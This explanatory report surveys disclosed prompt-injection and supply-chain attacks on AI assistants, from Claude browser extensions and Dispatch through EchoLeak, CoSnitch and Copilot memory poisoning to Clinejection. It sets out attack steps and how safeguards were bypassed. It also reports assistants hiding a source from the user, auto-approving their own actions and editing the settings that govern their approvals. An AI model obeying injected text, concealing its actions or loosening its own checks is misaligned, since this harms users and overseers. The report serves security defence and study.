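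Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic soon closed both reports. Anthropic said an earlier report already covered the fake clicks and that the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix". It classified the side-panel problem as informative because, it said, only its own extension sets the address, for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. Manifold then found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases later. The Hacker News unpacked that version, confirmed both findings and reported that there was no patch as of 14 July.

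The researchers called Anthropic's fixes partial because each one limited what an impostor could do, but none checked who sent the instruction. The limits still helped. After May, an attacker without another trick could start only nine tasks, and most users would see an approval request first.

Manifold's own proposal, a single line of code that rejects fake clicks, has a similar limitation. A script that controls the page could probably place an invisible button where the user is about to click, and the browser would mark that click as real. The proposal would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but the extension would still treat a click as proof of what the user wants, even on a page the attacker can alter.

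The extension misidentified the sender before the model received the prompt, so changing the model would not have fixed either problem. Manifold got the same results with Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models.

### What a malicious extension gains from Claude

ClaudeBleed and the fake clicks both require the victim to have a malicious extension already, and such a victim is arguably in serious trouble even without these attacks. Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, accepts that a malicious extension can read sensitive pages and act through the user's open accounts.

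Claude gives an attacker more new access when the extension has few permissions of its own. An extension that the user allows on every website can already read Gmail, but one that runs only on claude.ai can reach the user's mail, files and private code only through Claude. The narrower extension is also easier to get onto a victim's computer because it requests fewer permissions. Instead of writing their own, attackers could compromise an update to a legitimate extension or exploit a flaw in one.

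The objection doesn't apply to ShadowPrompt, which only required the user to visit a web page. It is also weak when the assistant can act outside the browser, because even an extension with access to every website normally cannot run programs on the computer.

### Claude Dispatch: from a web page to the desktop

Dispatch lets a user send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which carries them out with the computer's files and applications. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to it. An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send commands to the desktop agent.

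In Weizman's test, a script in the claude.ai page opened Dispatch and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not recognise the package. The script, posing as the user, replied with reassurance, and Claude went ahead. The package opened the Calculator app, a harmless way to prove that code had run. Weizman had written the prompts by hand, so the test doesn't show how well an automated attack would handle other objections from Claude.

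Claude asked for permission, but the approval prompts appeared in the web page that the script controlled, and the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards permission requests to the user and denies them after ten minutes without an answer. The time limit protects someone who has walked away from the computer, but it does not help when an attacker can answer within a second.

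The owner might have had some warning, since Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains that the phone receives a notification when Claude needs approval. But the script could already have approved the request by the time the owner looked at the phone. An approval prompt is an independent check only if the attacker who makes the request cannot also answer it, which is the reason to send approvals through a separate channel.

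The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) distinguishes what Forever Security tested from what it only described.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A script on claude.ai can send tasks to Claude Desktop | Demonstrated, with the browser and the desktop app on one computer |
| The script can approve Claude's requests | Demonstrated |
| The attacker can run code on the computer | Demonstrated by opening Calculator |
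| The attacker could steal files or install a backdoor | Described as a possible consequence |
| The extension could reach a second computer on the same Claude account | Described |
| An extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop | Described; Forever Security says it has seen the necessary setup on customers' work computers |
| Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack | Asserted, with a follow-up article planned |

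The claim about a second computer is plausible, because Dispatch exists to connect devices. It is the most serious claim for employers. A company could control every extension on its laptops and still be exposed through an employee's home browser, if the employee uses one personal Claude account on both machines. The attack would need Dispatch to be on, the work laptop to be awake and Claude Desktop to be open.

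The claim about other features needs more support. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says that users can start Cowork sessions from claude.ai and that the desktop version can use local files. This fits Weizman's concern that a website can direct an agent on the computer, but it does not show that a script could get past the checks in those features.

Two changes would each have blocked part of the attack. If Dispatch had accepted tasks only from the owner's phone, the extension could not have reached the computer through it, but it could still have read and written the owner's conversations on claude.ai. If the approval buttons had appeared only on the phone, the script could still have sent requests, but the owner would have had to approve them. A stronger login would not have helped, because the script worked inside a session the owner had already opened.

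Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid on 19 May but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. On 13 October, according to the researchers, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The attack still worked when Weizman published on 4 November. Anthropic's help page, updated a few days earlier, said Dispatch was closed to new users but existing users on some individual plans could "keep using it for now". It did not mention retirement. The researchers knew of no real attacks.

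### One extension against five browser products

In September 2026 Forever Security published BragJack, a test that used one extension against AI assistants in five products: Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini Live in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. All five run on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome.

In each product, the model runs on the vendor's servers and sends commands to a component in the browser, which carries them out. The component accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Forever Security's extension used two common permissions, one to alter web pages and one to alter network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page. The extension could then send commands as if it were the vendor.

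The vendors had given their components very different powers, as the results in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) show.

| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Public vulnerability record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Rated 8.8; Google fixed it in January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | No | None |
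| Edge | Yes | No | No | Rated 4.2; Microsoft fixed it in July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | None |

Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because the extension could direct Comet's agent and read any file on the computer. In Chrome, the extension could not direct an agent, but it could turn on the camera and microphone. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has warned that a privileged assistant may let an attacker send commands to the core of the browser, which web pages and extensions normally cannot do.

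The test is good evidence that the mistake is not specific to Anthropic, because five companies had each built an assistant that obeyed any code running in a trusted page. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because one company chose the products and ran every test. Google's and Microsoft's fixes support two of the findings, but the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's account. That account is inconsistent about whether the user has to click once after installing the extension or not at all. Since every product tested used Chromium, the results may not apply to assistants in other browsers.

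A second team, Zenity, found a different weakness in much the same group of products. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, it showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could make five browser agents act against their users. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists the agents as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attacks used indirect prompt injection against agents that were working for their real users, so checking the sender of every command would not have stopped them.

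## Microsoft Copilot: an email that passed three safeguards in turn

In the attack known as EchoLeak, an outsider emailed an employee, and Microsoft 365 Copilot passed the company's private data to the outsider while answering a question from that employee. The employee asked the question themselves, whereas in most of the browser attacks someone else sent Claude commands in the user's name. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May. Aim published the details on 11 June, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

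### How the email reached the model

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's records. It first searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, then adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider can get text into the model's input by emailing one of them.

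The attacker still needs Copilot to select that email. Retrieval software commonly converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email would match only a few questions. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim instead wrote one very long email with sections on everyday subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, each containing the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email when the employee asked about various topics, although Ravia doesn't say how often.

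The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company directs the model to the company's internal data. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's access on behalf of an attacker.

### Three safeguards and their assumptions

Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, to keep malicious instructions from reaching Copilot's main model. The classifier works only if such instructions look like orders to an AI. Aim wrote its email to address the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ordinary work email is full of instructions to staff, so a classifier strict enough to block this message would probably block many harmless ones. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of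 real injections to train on.

The second safeguard removed external links from Copilot's answers. A link's address can contain stolen data, which the site's owner receives when someone clicks the link. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows links to be written in more than one way. The filter caught the usual form but missed the one that puts a link's label in one place and its address in another. Aim now had a working attack, but the employee still had to click the link.

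Browsers load images without a click, and the filter also missed images written in the second form. The third safeguard, a content security policy, blocked these images because the attacker's domain was not on its list of domains the page could load from. But the policy allowed requests to approved Microsoft domains, and some Microsoft services fetch any address they receive. Aim first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found one in Teams without this condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

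| Way out | Safeguards it had to pass after the classifier | What the employee had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link in the answer | Link filter | Click the link |
| Image fetched through SharePoint | Link filter and content security policy | Accept an invitation to the attacker's site |
| Image fetched through Teams | Link filter and content security policy | Nothing beyond using Copilot |

To become zero-click, the attack had to use an image instead of a link, but the browser blocked the image until the attack used the Teams route. Even with that route, the employee had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

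The employee might have become suspicious if Copilot had named an unfamiliar email as a source. In its email, Aim told the "recipient" not to mention the message, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction.

Microsoft's fix is good evidence that the attack worked, but Ravia gives no success rate. He claims that no administrator setting could have prevented it, but companies can exclude labelled files from Copilot, which would have reduced what the attacker could steal. Aim was also developing a product to block this kind of attack.

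### What the attacker would have kept

If the classifier had caught the email, the attacker could have reworded it and sent it again. If the link filter had recognised both ways of writing an address, it would have blocked both the link and the image, because they depended on the same gap. The attacker could still have distorted Copilot's answers but would have needed another way to get data out.

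A stricter content security policy would have blocked the image but not the one-click attack, because the policy controls what a page loads by itself, not where an employee goes by clicking a link.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, suggest separating the data instead. If Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, the attack would fail whatever the email contained. But Copilot would then also ignore some relevant information, such as a new client's message about the project an employee is asking about. Reddy and Gujral based their analysis on public accounts and did not test their proposals.

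### When layers multiply protection

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that an attack fails if any one of them works. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. Without that assumption, the chance is

P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails) × P(third fails | first and second fail)

where the bar means "given that". Protection multiplies fully only when getting past one safeguard makes the next no easier to pass.

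Even independent safeguards protect much less well against an attacker who can work on them one at a time. In the same example, an attacker who must beat all three at once, and learns nothing from failure, needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which safeguard blocked an attempt, and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones, needs about ten attempts per safeguard, or 30 in total.

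Aim's researchers were close to the second position. They could see whether a link remained in Copilot's answer, and they could read the list of approved domains, since any browser that opens the page receives it. The link filter and the policy also followed fixed rules, so a method that got past them once would keep working until Microsoft changed something.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of attacking safeguards in turn. The researchers protected an open model with one classifier that checked requests and another that checked answers, then tried to obtain dangerous information. A standard attack, which rephrases the request persuasively, never succeeded on their most harmful set of requests. They then developed a way past each component and combined them into one attack, which succeeded on 71% of the same requests. In this test, the attacker could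 see which component had refused. When the researchers prepared the attack on a substitute system, without practising on the real one, it still succeeded 33% of the time.

The safeguards also rejected 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could tolerate. McKenzie and colleagues studied users trying to misuse a model, so their percentages don't apply directly to emails sent to Copilot. But the experiment shows that a layered system can appear to stop every ordinary attack and still fail against someone who attacks it one layer at a time.

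In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but EchoLeak shows that the guarantee can be narrow. The link filter and the browser both worked reliably, with the filter removing the links it recognised and the browser refusing domains that weren't on the list, but neither rule covered every way data could leave.

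Safeguards at different layers also don't always back one another up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes a proof that a defence at one layer gives no coverage against an attack confined to another, which is a good reason to have safeguards at several layers. In EchoLeak, the link filter and the content security policy overlapped only for images. For the clickable link, the filter was the only safeguard after the classifier.

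### The approved domains fail again

A year later, another Microsoft service gave attackers a way around the list of approved domains. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security vendor Varonis, describes an attack on the company search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing a prompt, which made Copilot search the victim's email and include an image in its answer. Copilot's software made such images harmless only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

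Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports a broader problem. Copilot runs inside many Microsoft applications, each with its own content security policy. Rehberger found that the rules for fonts were looser than those for images, so he could send data out by having Copilot display a page that loaded a font from his server. He concluded that the policy was not a reliable security boundary for Copilot. Microsoft closed this route in March 2026.

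Rehberger thinks Microsoft can realistically control only one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the routes by which data can leave, because Copilot needs to read both private data and outside content to be useful. If he is right, Microsoft has to find every such route in a large and changing set of services, while an attacker needs to find only one.

### CoSnitch: a link that runs itself and a memory that lasts

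EchoLeak stole data when Copilot answered a question. An attacker who can alter Copilot's memory can also influence later conversations, because memory stores facts and instructions about the user that the assistant adds to future chats. Planting false facts or instructions there is called memory poisoning. The effect resembles Pentera's change to a Claude user's preferences, but the attacker doesn't need the victim's login.

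Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's version for consumers:

- A link could open Copilot with a prompt already entered and run it immediately.
- Copilot could put private data into a web address and then visit that address.
- A web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

Varonis researchers found the first flaw by questioning Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a prompt automatically, then asked about each reason Copilot gave. One answer described an undocumented setting that Copilot said no longer worked. When they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran automatically.

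In the main demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to Copilot. When the victim clicked such a link, Copilot looked up the sender of the latest message in that account and sent that person's address to an outside server. Varonis says the prompt keeps running even if the victim closes the tab immediately. In another test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

The safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed would have done little to stop this attack. The prompt arrived as the user's own request, so there was no outside text for a classifier to examine. Copilot visited the attacker's address itself, so the attack didn't need Copilot to show the user a link or the browser to load an image.

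The three flaws don't all depend on one another, although Varonis presents them as one chain. The link and the web request together are enough to steal data, and the summarised page can plant a memory without either of them. Varonis says a prompt in a link could also have written to memory, which would connect all three flaws, but its memory demonstration used the summarised page.

Fixing any one flaw would therefore still have left an attack possible. If links had only been able to fill in a prompt, not submit it, the user would have had to press Enter before any data left, but a web page could still have changed Copilot's memory. If Copilot had refused to visit addresses containing private data, the attacker could still have run prompts but would have needed another way to receive the results. If Copilot had asked before saving a memory, the attacker could still have stolen data with every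 click but would have had more trouble influencing later conversations.

Rehberger had already combined a planted memory with data theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot. He hid instructions in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document, asked whether the summary was helpful, and saved a new memory when the user answered. Waiting for the answer made the attack more reliable. From then on, whenever the user mentioned a password or code, Copilot sent it to Rehberger's server. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed the problem.

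Like Pentera's planted preference, a planted memory remains after the user changes their password or computer. It may also be hard to investigate, because memory actions in Microsoft 365 Copilot did not appear in its audit logs, according to Microsoft documentation from April 2026 that Rehberger cites. The user did see a small "Memory updated" notice, but it is easy to miss.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of 36 incidents, found that attacks on AI products grew from three stages to five over three years. It argues that companies should defend against the later stages as well as the initial injection.

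### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses have tried to plant memories in AI assistants to advertise. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, in links sent by email over 60 days. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

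A typical link sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button and opened the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, whose makers advertise them as a way to appear in more AI answers.

CoSnitch and the advertising links both use a link to put someone else's words into the user's side of the conversation, and a saved memory can make the effect last. The companies behind the advertising links had a milder aim, which was to get recommendations rather than passwords. But their prompts were in real use, while CoSnitch is known only from researchers' tests. A biased memory can also do serious harm if it affects medical or financial advice. In a security example from Varonis, a planted memory made Copilot describe a known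 software flaw as harmless.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed an assistant's memory or later advice. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier.

Planted praise can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models recommended wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to promote a brand. The instruction raised the GPT models' recommendation rate for the brand by 23 percentage points but lowered Claude Sonnet's by 18 and Claude Opus's by 46. The instruction was in a retrieved document, and models might be less likely to discount one in a saved memory. The result also suggests that a company could harm a competitor by planting obvious praise for the competitor's products where models that react as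 Claude did will find it.

### Fixes and known use

Microsoft fixed both EchoLeak and CoSnitch on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Copilot began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

CoSnitch took longer to fix. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rates the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, 8.8 out of 10 and describes it as fully mitigated, but has not explained how it fixed the problem, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft's advisory credits three people, only one of them from Varonis, which suggests that the flaw was not especially hard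 to find.

Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak, CoSnitch or SearchLeak. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. The CoSnitch advisory records no exploitation, and Varonis found no evidence of any. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records no exploitation of SearchLeak. Varonis warns businesses about CoSnitch, but according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026), Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers.

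Fixing the flaw prevents new attacks but does not necessarily delete instructions planted earlier. Neither Varonis nor Microsoft's advisory mentions a clean-up of existing memories. Users can open Copilot's memory settings and delete anything they don't recognise.

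## Coding assistants: settings that remove approval, and the Cline release compromise

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works in editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It is separate from the Microsoft assistants, also called Copilot, that answer questions about email and documents. In agent mode, it can edit a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. The developer's approval is the main check on those commands, but until August 2025 Copilot could edit the file that controlled whether it needed that approval.

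### An assistant that could edit its own settings

Johann Rehberger, who also planted memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, noticed that GitHub Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking. It saved changes immediately, while many other editors wait for the developer to accept them. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, he explains that he then looked in that folder for a setting an attacker could use. He found an experimental one, available in the standard version of VS Code, that automatically approved all of Copilot's actions.

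For his demonstration, Rehberger planted instructions in a source code file. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, Copilot followed the instructions and added the setting to the project's settings file. Copilot could then run commands without asking for approval, and the next instruction made it open the Calculator app. Rehberger also used the method to download malware and connect the computer to a server that could send it more commands. Instructions in a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's output could have started the same attack.

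The approval prompt worked correctly for commands, but nothing protected the file that switched the prompt off, so a developer who would have refused a strange command was never asked to approve it.

Rehberger also tried hiding the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was less reliable, because models often refuse such instructions and VS Code marks unusual characters.

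Rehberger reported the flaw (CVE-2025-53773) on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed it in its August updates. The vulnerability database GCVE lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 as affected, so the problem extended beyond the editor in his demonstration. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation but rated the technical impact "total". According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a researcher posted in November about bypassing the fix and said Microsoft had released another.

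### Why permission to write files can be enough

Some files contain instructions that programs follow when they read them. An editor may run the tasks listed in a project file when a developer opens the folder. A coding assistant loads its list of tools from one file and its rules for which commands need approval from another. An agent that can write to these files can therefore control what other programs do, including programs with more permissions than the agent has.

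Rehberger found several such files besides the one containing the approval setting. Copilot could write to the file that lists the editor's tasks, or add a malicious MCP server to the project. Developers often use several assistants in one folder, so an attacker could also use one assistant to loosen the restrictions on another.

The same weakness appeared in Amp, another coding agent, which an attacker could trick into giving itself permission to run new commands. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) notes that agents in Rehberger's reports often use a permitted file write to give themselves more dangerous tools. Attackers can also exploit commands that an agent may run without approval because they seem harmless. Claude Code allowed a few such network commands, including ones that look up a website's address. An attacker could have Claude put stolen data into the name it looked up,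 which would send the data to a server the attacker controlled.

If Microsoft had protected only the approval setting, an attacker could have used the task file instead. If Copilot had required approval for every edit, the attacker would have needed the developer to accept a visible change to the settings. That would have made the attack harder, although approval fatigue would weaken the protection. Requiring approval only for files that control what other programs do would cause fewer interruptions, but the vendor would need a complete list of those files, and every new tool a developer installs can add to it.

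A more resistant model would help, but probably not enough. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot Chat and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that developers still need to watch what the model does. Newer models may do better, but their resistance doesn't help if someone else has already written the settings file.

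Write access is less dangerous when no program runs or takes instructions from the files the agent can change, or when anything that runs is confined to a sandbox. Few coding projects meet the first condition, because their purpose is to produce files for a computer to run.

### Worms that plant configuration files

In 2026, attackers began planting configuration files for coding assistants without having to trick a model. On 25 February, the security company Check Point disclosed two flaws, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, in how Claude Code handled a project's configuration. One involved hooks, commands that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session (Jerry, 2026, *CVE-2025-59536*). A separate flaw let a changed setting redirect Claude Code's traffic and expose the user's access key.

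By summer, criminals were using hooks in worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves between computers or projects. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes one called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads through public collections of software packages. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and other coding assistants. It adds its own start-up hook and leaves the developer's existing ones working. The worm then runs at the start of every session, steals passwords and keys, and uses the developer's GitHub access to spread.

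For assistants that read rules from a text file, the worm adds an instruction to run its program and not mention it to the user. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes another method, in which the worm adds a task that VS Code runs when someone opens the folder. The first method works only if the model follows the instruction, while VS Code runs the task without involving the model.

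| File changed | What acts on it | Does the model have to follow an injected instruction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot's approval setting | The editor stops asking for approval | Yes, to change the setting and then to run the command |
| Start-up hook | The assistant's software runs a command | No |
| Folder-opening task | The code editor runs a command | No |
| Rules file | The model reads it as standing instructions | Yes |

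Training a model to resist prompt injection can't stop a hook, because the software runs the hook's command without involving the model. Tenable argues that these configuration files are uniquely attractive to attackers because developers trust them, editors run them and models follow them. However, few individual files have all three properties. Rules work by instructing the model, so a defence against them may not work against hooks, and vice versa.

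A worm that stores these files in a shared project can reach people who never installed the infected package. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security vendor Pillar, describes a related worm that used a stolen GitHub login to add configuration files to every project the victim could change. Downloading such a project and opening it in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code could run the worm, in several cases without a prompt. Fogel reports that the worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026, though this count does not show how many developers ran it.

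These files persist into later sessions, like the preference Pentera planted in a Claude account, but in a shared project they also reach the victim's colleagues. According to Forkast, the attackers' switch from triggering on package installation to triggering on folder opening matters because defenders had focused on install scripts.

Attackers have also adapted to AI tools that scan packages for malware. In the worm's file, Tenable found requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons, written as comments, which the computer ignores. They were meant to make the scanning model refuse to analyse the file. Tenable advises treating such a refusal as a warning sign and reviewing any change to an assistant's configuration as carefully as a change to code. Tenable sells security software, but neither measure requires its products.

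Malware can also avoid approval prompts by launching an assistant with options that skip its permission checks. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an August 2025 attack that did this through infected versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware launched the AI assistants already installed on the victim's computer and used them to find and steal data.

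### How Cline built and released its software

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers can install as an extension for their editor or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. Its code is in a public repository on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature.

Like many software projects, Cline automates routine work with GitHub Actions workflows. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs at a set time or in response to an event, such as a new issue. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary computer, which it then discards. One of Cline's workflows ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, built the latest version of the software and published it for people willing to test unfinished releases.

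Publishing requires a token, which a program uses like a password. GitHub stores such secrets and provides them only to workflows set up to receive them. Cline's nightly workflow had tokens for three places that distribute its software: the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

A build also needs many packages written by other people. Downloading them every night is slow, so workflows can save the files in a cache. Each saved copy has a label, called a key, which the workflow calculates from the exact list of packages it needs. If a later run calculates the same key, it reuses the saved copy. The key shows which packages the copy is meant to contain, but not whether the files are correct or whether a trustworthy workflow saved them.

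### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues and write first replies. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Claude could read and change files, search the web and run commands on the temporary computer running the workflow. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so a stranger could write part of the prompt.

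The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens, and named the attack Clinejection. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes it in four steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a package before continuing. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, so the attacker's code starts before Claude can inspect it.
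2. That code fills the repository's cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes the older entries to make room.
3. The code saves its own files under the keys that the nightly workflow will look for.
4. At about 2 a.m., the nightly workflow loads those files, and the attacker's code runs on a computer that has the publishing tokens.

The package in the first step can look as if it belongs to Cline. Anyone can copy, or "fork", a public repository and add code to the copy. Snyk explains that GitHub then also makes that code available at the original repository's address. Khan tested this step on a copy of Cline's repository with Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

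The second step was necessary because a workflow cannot overwrite a cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once every 24 hours. It then began removing them as soon as a repository exceeded its limit, so an attacker could empty the cache and refill it within minutes. To demonstrate the risk, Khan had already released Cacheract, a tool that automates the process. GitHub's change was presumably meant to manage storage and was harmless in a repository where strangers could not run code.

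### Why withholding the tokens did not protect them

Cline had restricted the triage workflow so that it could read the code but not change it, and the only valuable secret the workflow received was a key for using Claude. Someone reviewing that workflow alone might reasonably have concluded that an attacker could waste some of Cline's money and post misleading comments on issues.

The restriction stopped the triage workflow from reading the publishing tokens, but the attacker could still leave code where a workflow with the tokens would later run it. GitHub let every workflow on the project's main branch read from and write to the same cache, so the least trusted workflow could supply files to one of the most trusted. Copilot's settings file had the same weakness, since an agent with limited powers could write something that a more powerful program would act on.

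Willison (2026), in his post on *Clinejection*, attributes the problem to the two workflows using the same cache key. Khan and Cline both say that any workflow on the main branch can write to the cache under any key, even if its own steps never mention caching. This explanation is more worrying because a developer could read the whole triage workflow without finding a reference to the cache.

Cline protected its official releases more than its nightly ones. The official workflow did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens per publisher, not per product, and Cline published its nightly and official extensions under one identity. On npm, both kinds of release used the same package. Anyone with a nightly token could therefore publish an official release to that token's registry, and the registries had no way to check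 whether a Cline maintainer had approved it.

### The reports, the patch and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer for more than five weeks. During that time, someone else found his tests.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | He contacts a Cline developer and then the chief executive, without a reply |
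| 28 January | An unknown user opens an issue in Cline's repository with a title like those in Khan's tests |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflow fails in unusual ways |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the triage workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | Someone tells Khan anonymously that they have working Cline tokens, and he informs Cline |
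| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI on npm |
| 17 February, by 11:30 a.m. | Cline releases a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revokes the stolen token |

Cline had revoked the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tokens correctly, but it deleted the wrong token on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The stolen token was still active but did not appear on that page. Cline now tests whether an old token still works instead of relying on a list.

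Cline should have run that test a week earlier, after receiving the anonymous message. Instead, it replied that the replacement was complete and that it had found no unauthorised releases. There had been none at that point, but someone could still have held a working token without having used it yet. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

A second safeguard was also incomplete. Cline normally used npm's trusted publishing, in which GitHub proves to npm that a release comes from an approved workflow, so no long-lived token is needed. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) concludes from the package's public data that Cline had left the older, token-based method switched on. The attacker could therefore publish with the stolen token.

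Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that his company, StepSecurity, flagged the compromised release 14 minutes after it appeared, because it came from a user account and lacked the usual proof of origin. Version 2.3.0 nevertheless stayed available for about eight hours.

### What the unauthorised release did

Version 2.3.0 contained the same Cline program as the previous official release. The attacker had added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. The attacker had apparently used a third AI agent, separate from Cline and OpenClaw, to compromise the release.

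StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, roughly what the package would normally receive in eight hours, given Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads in the preceding month. Automated systems also download packages, and one person may download a package several times, so this count doesn't measure how many people were affected. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

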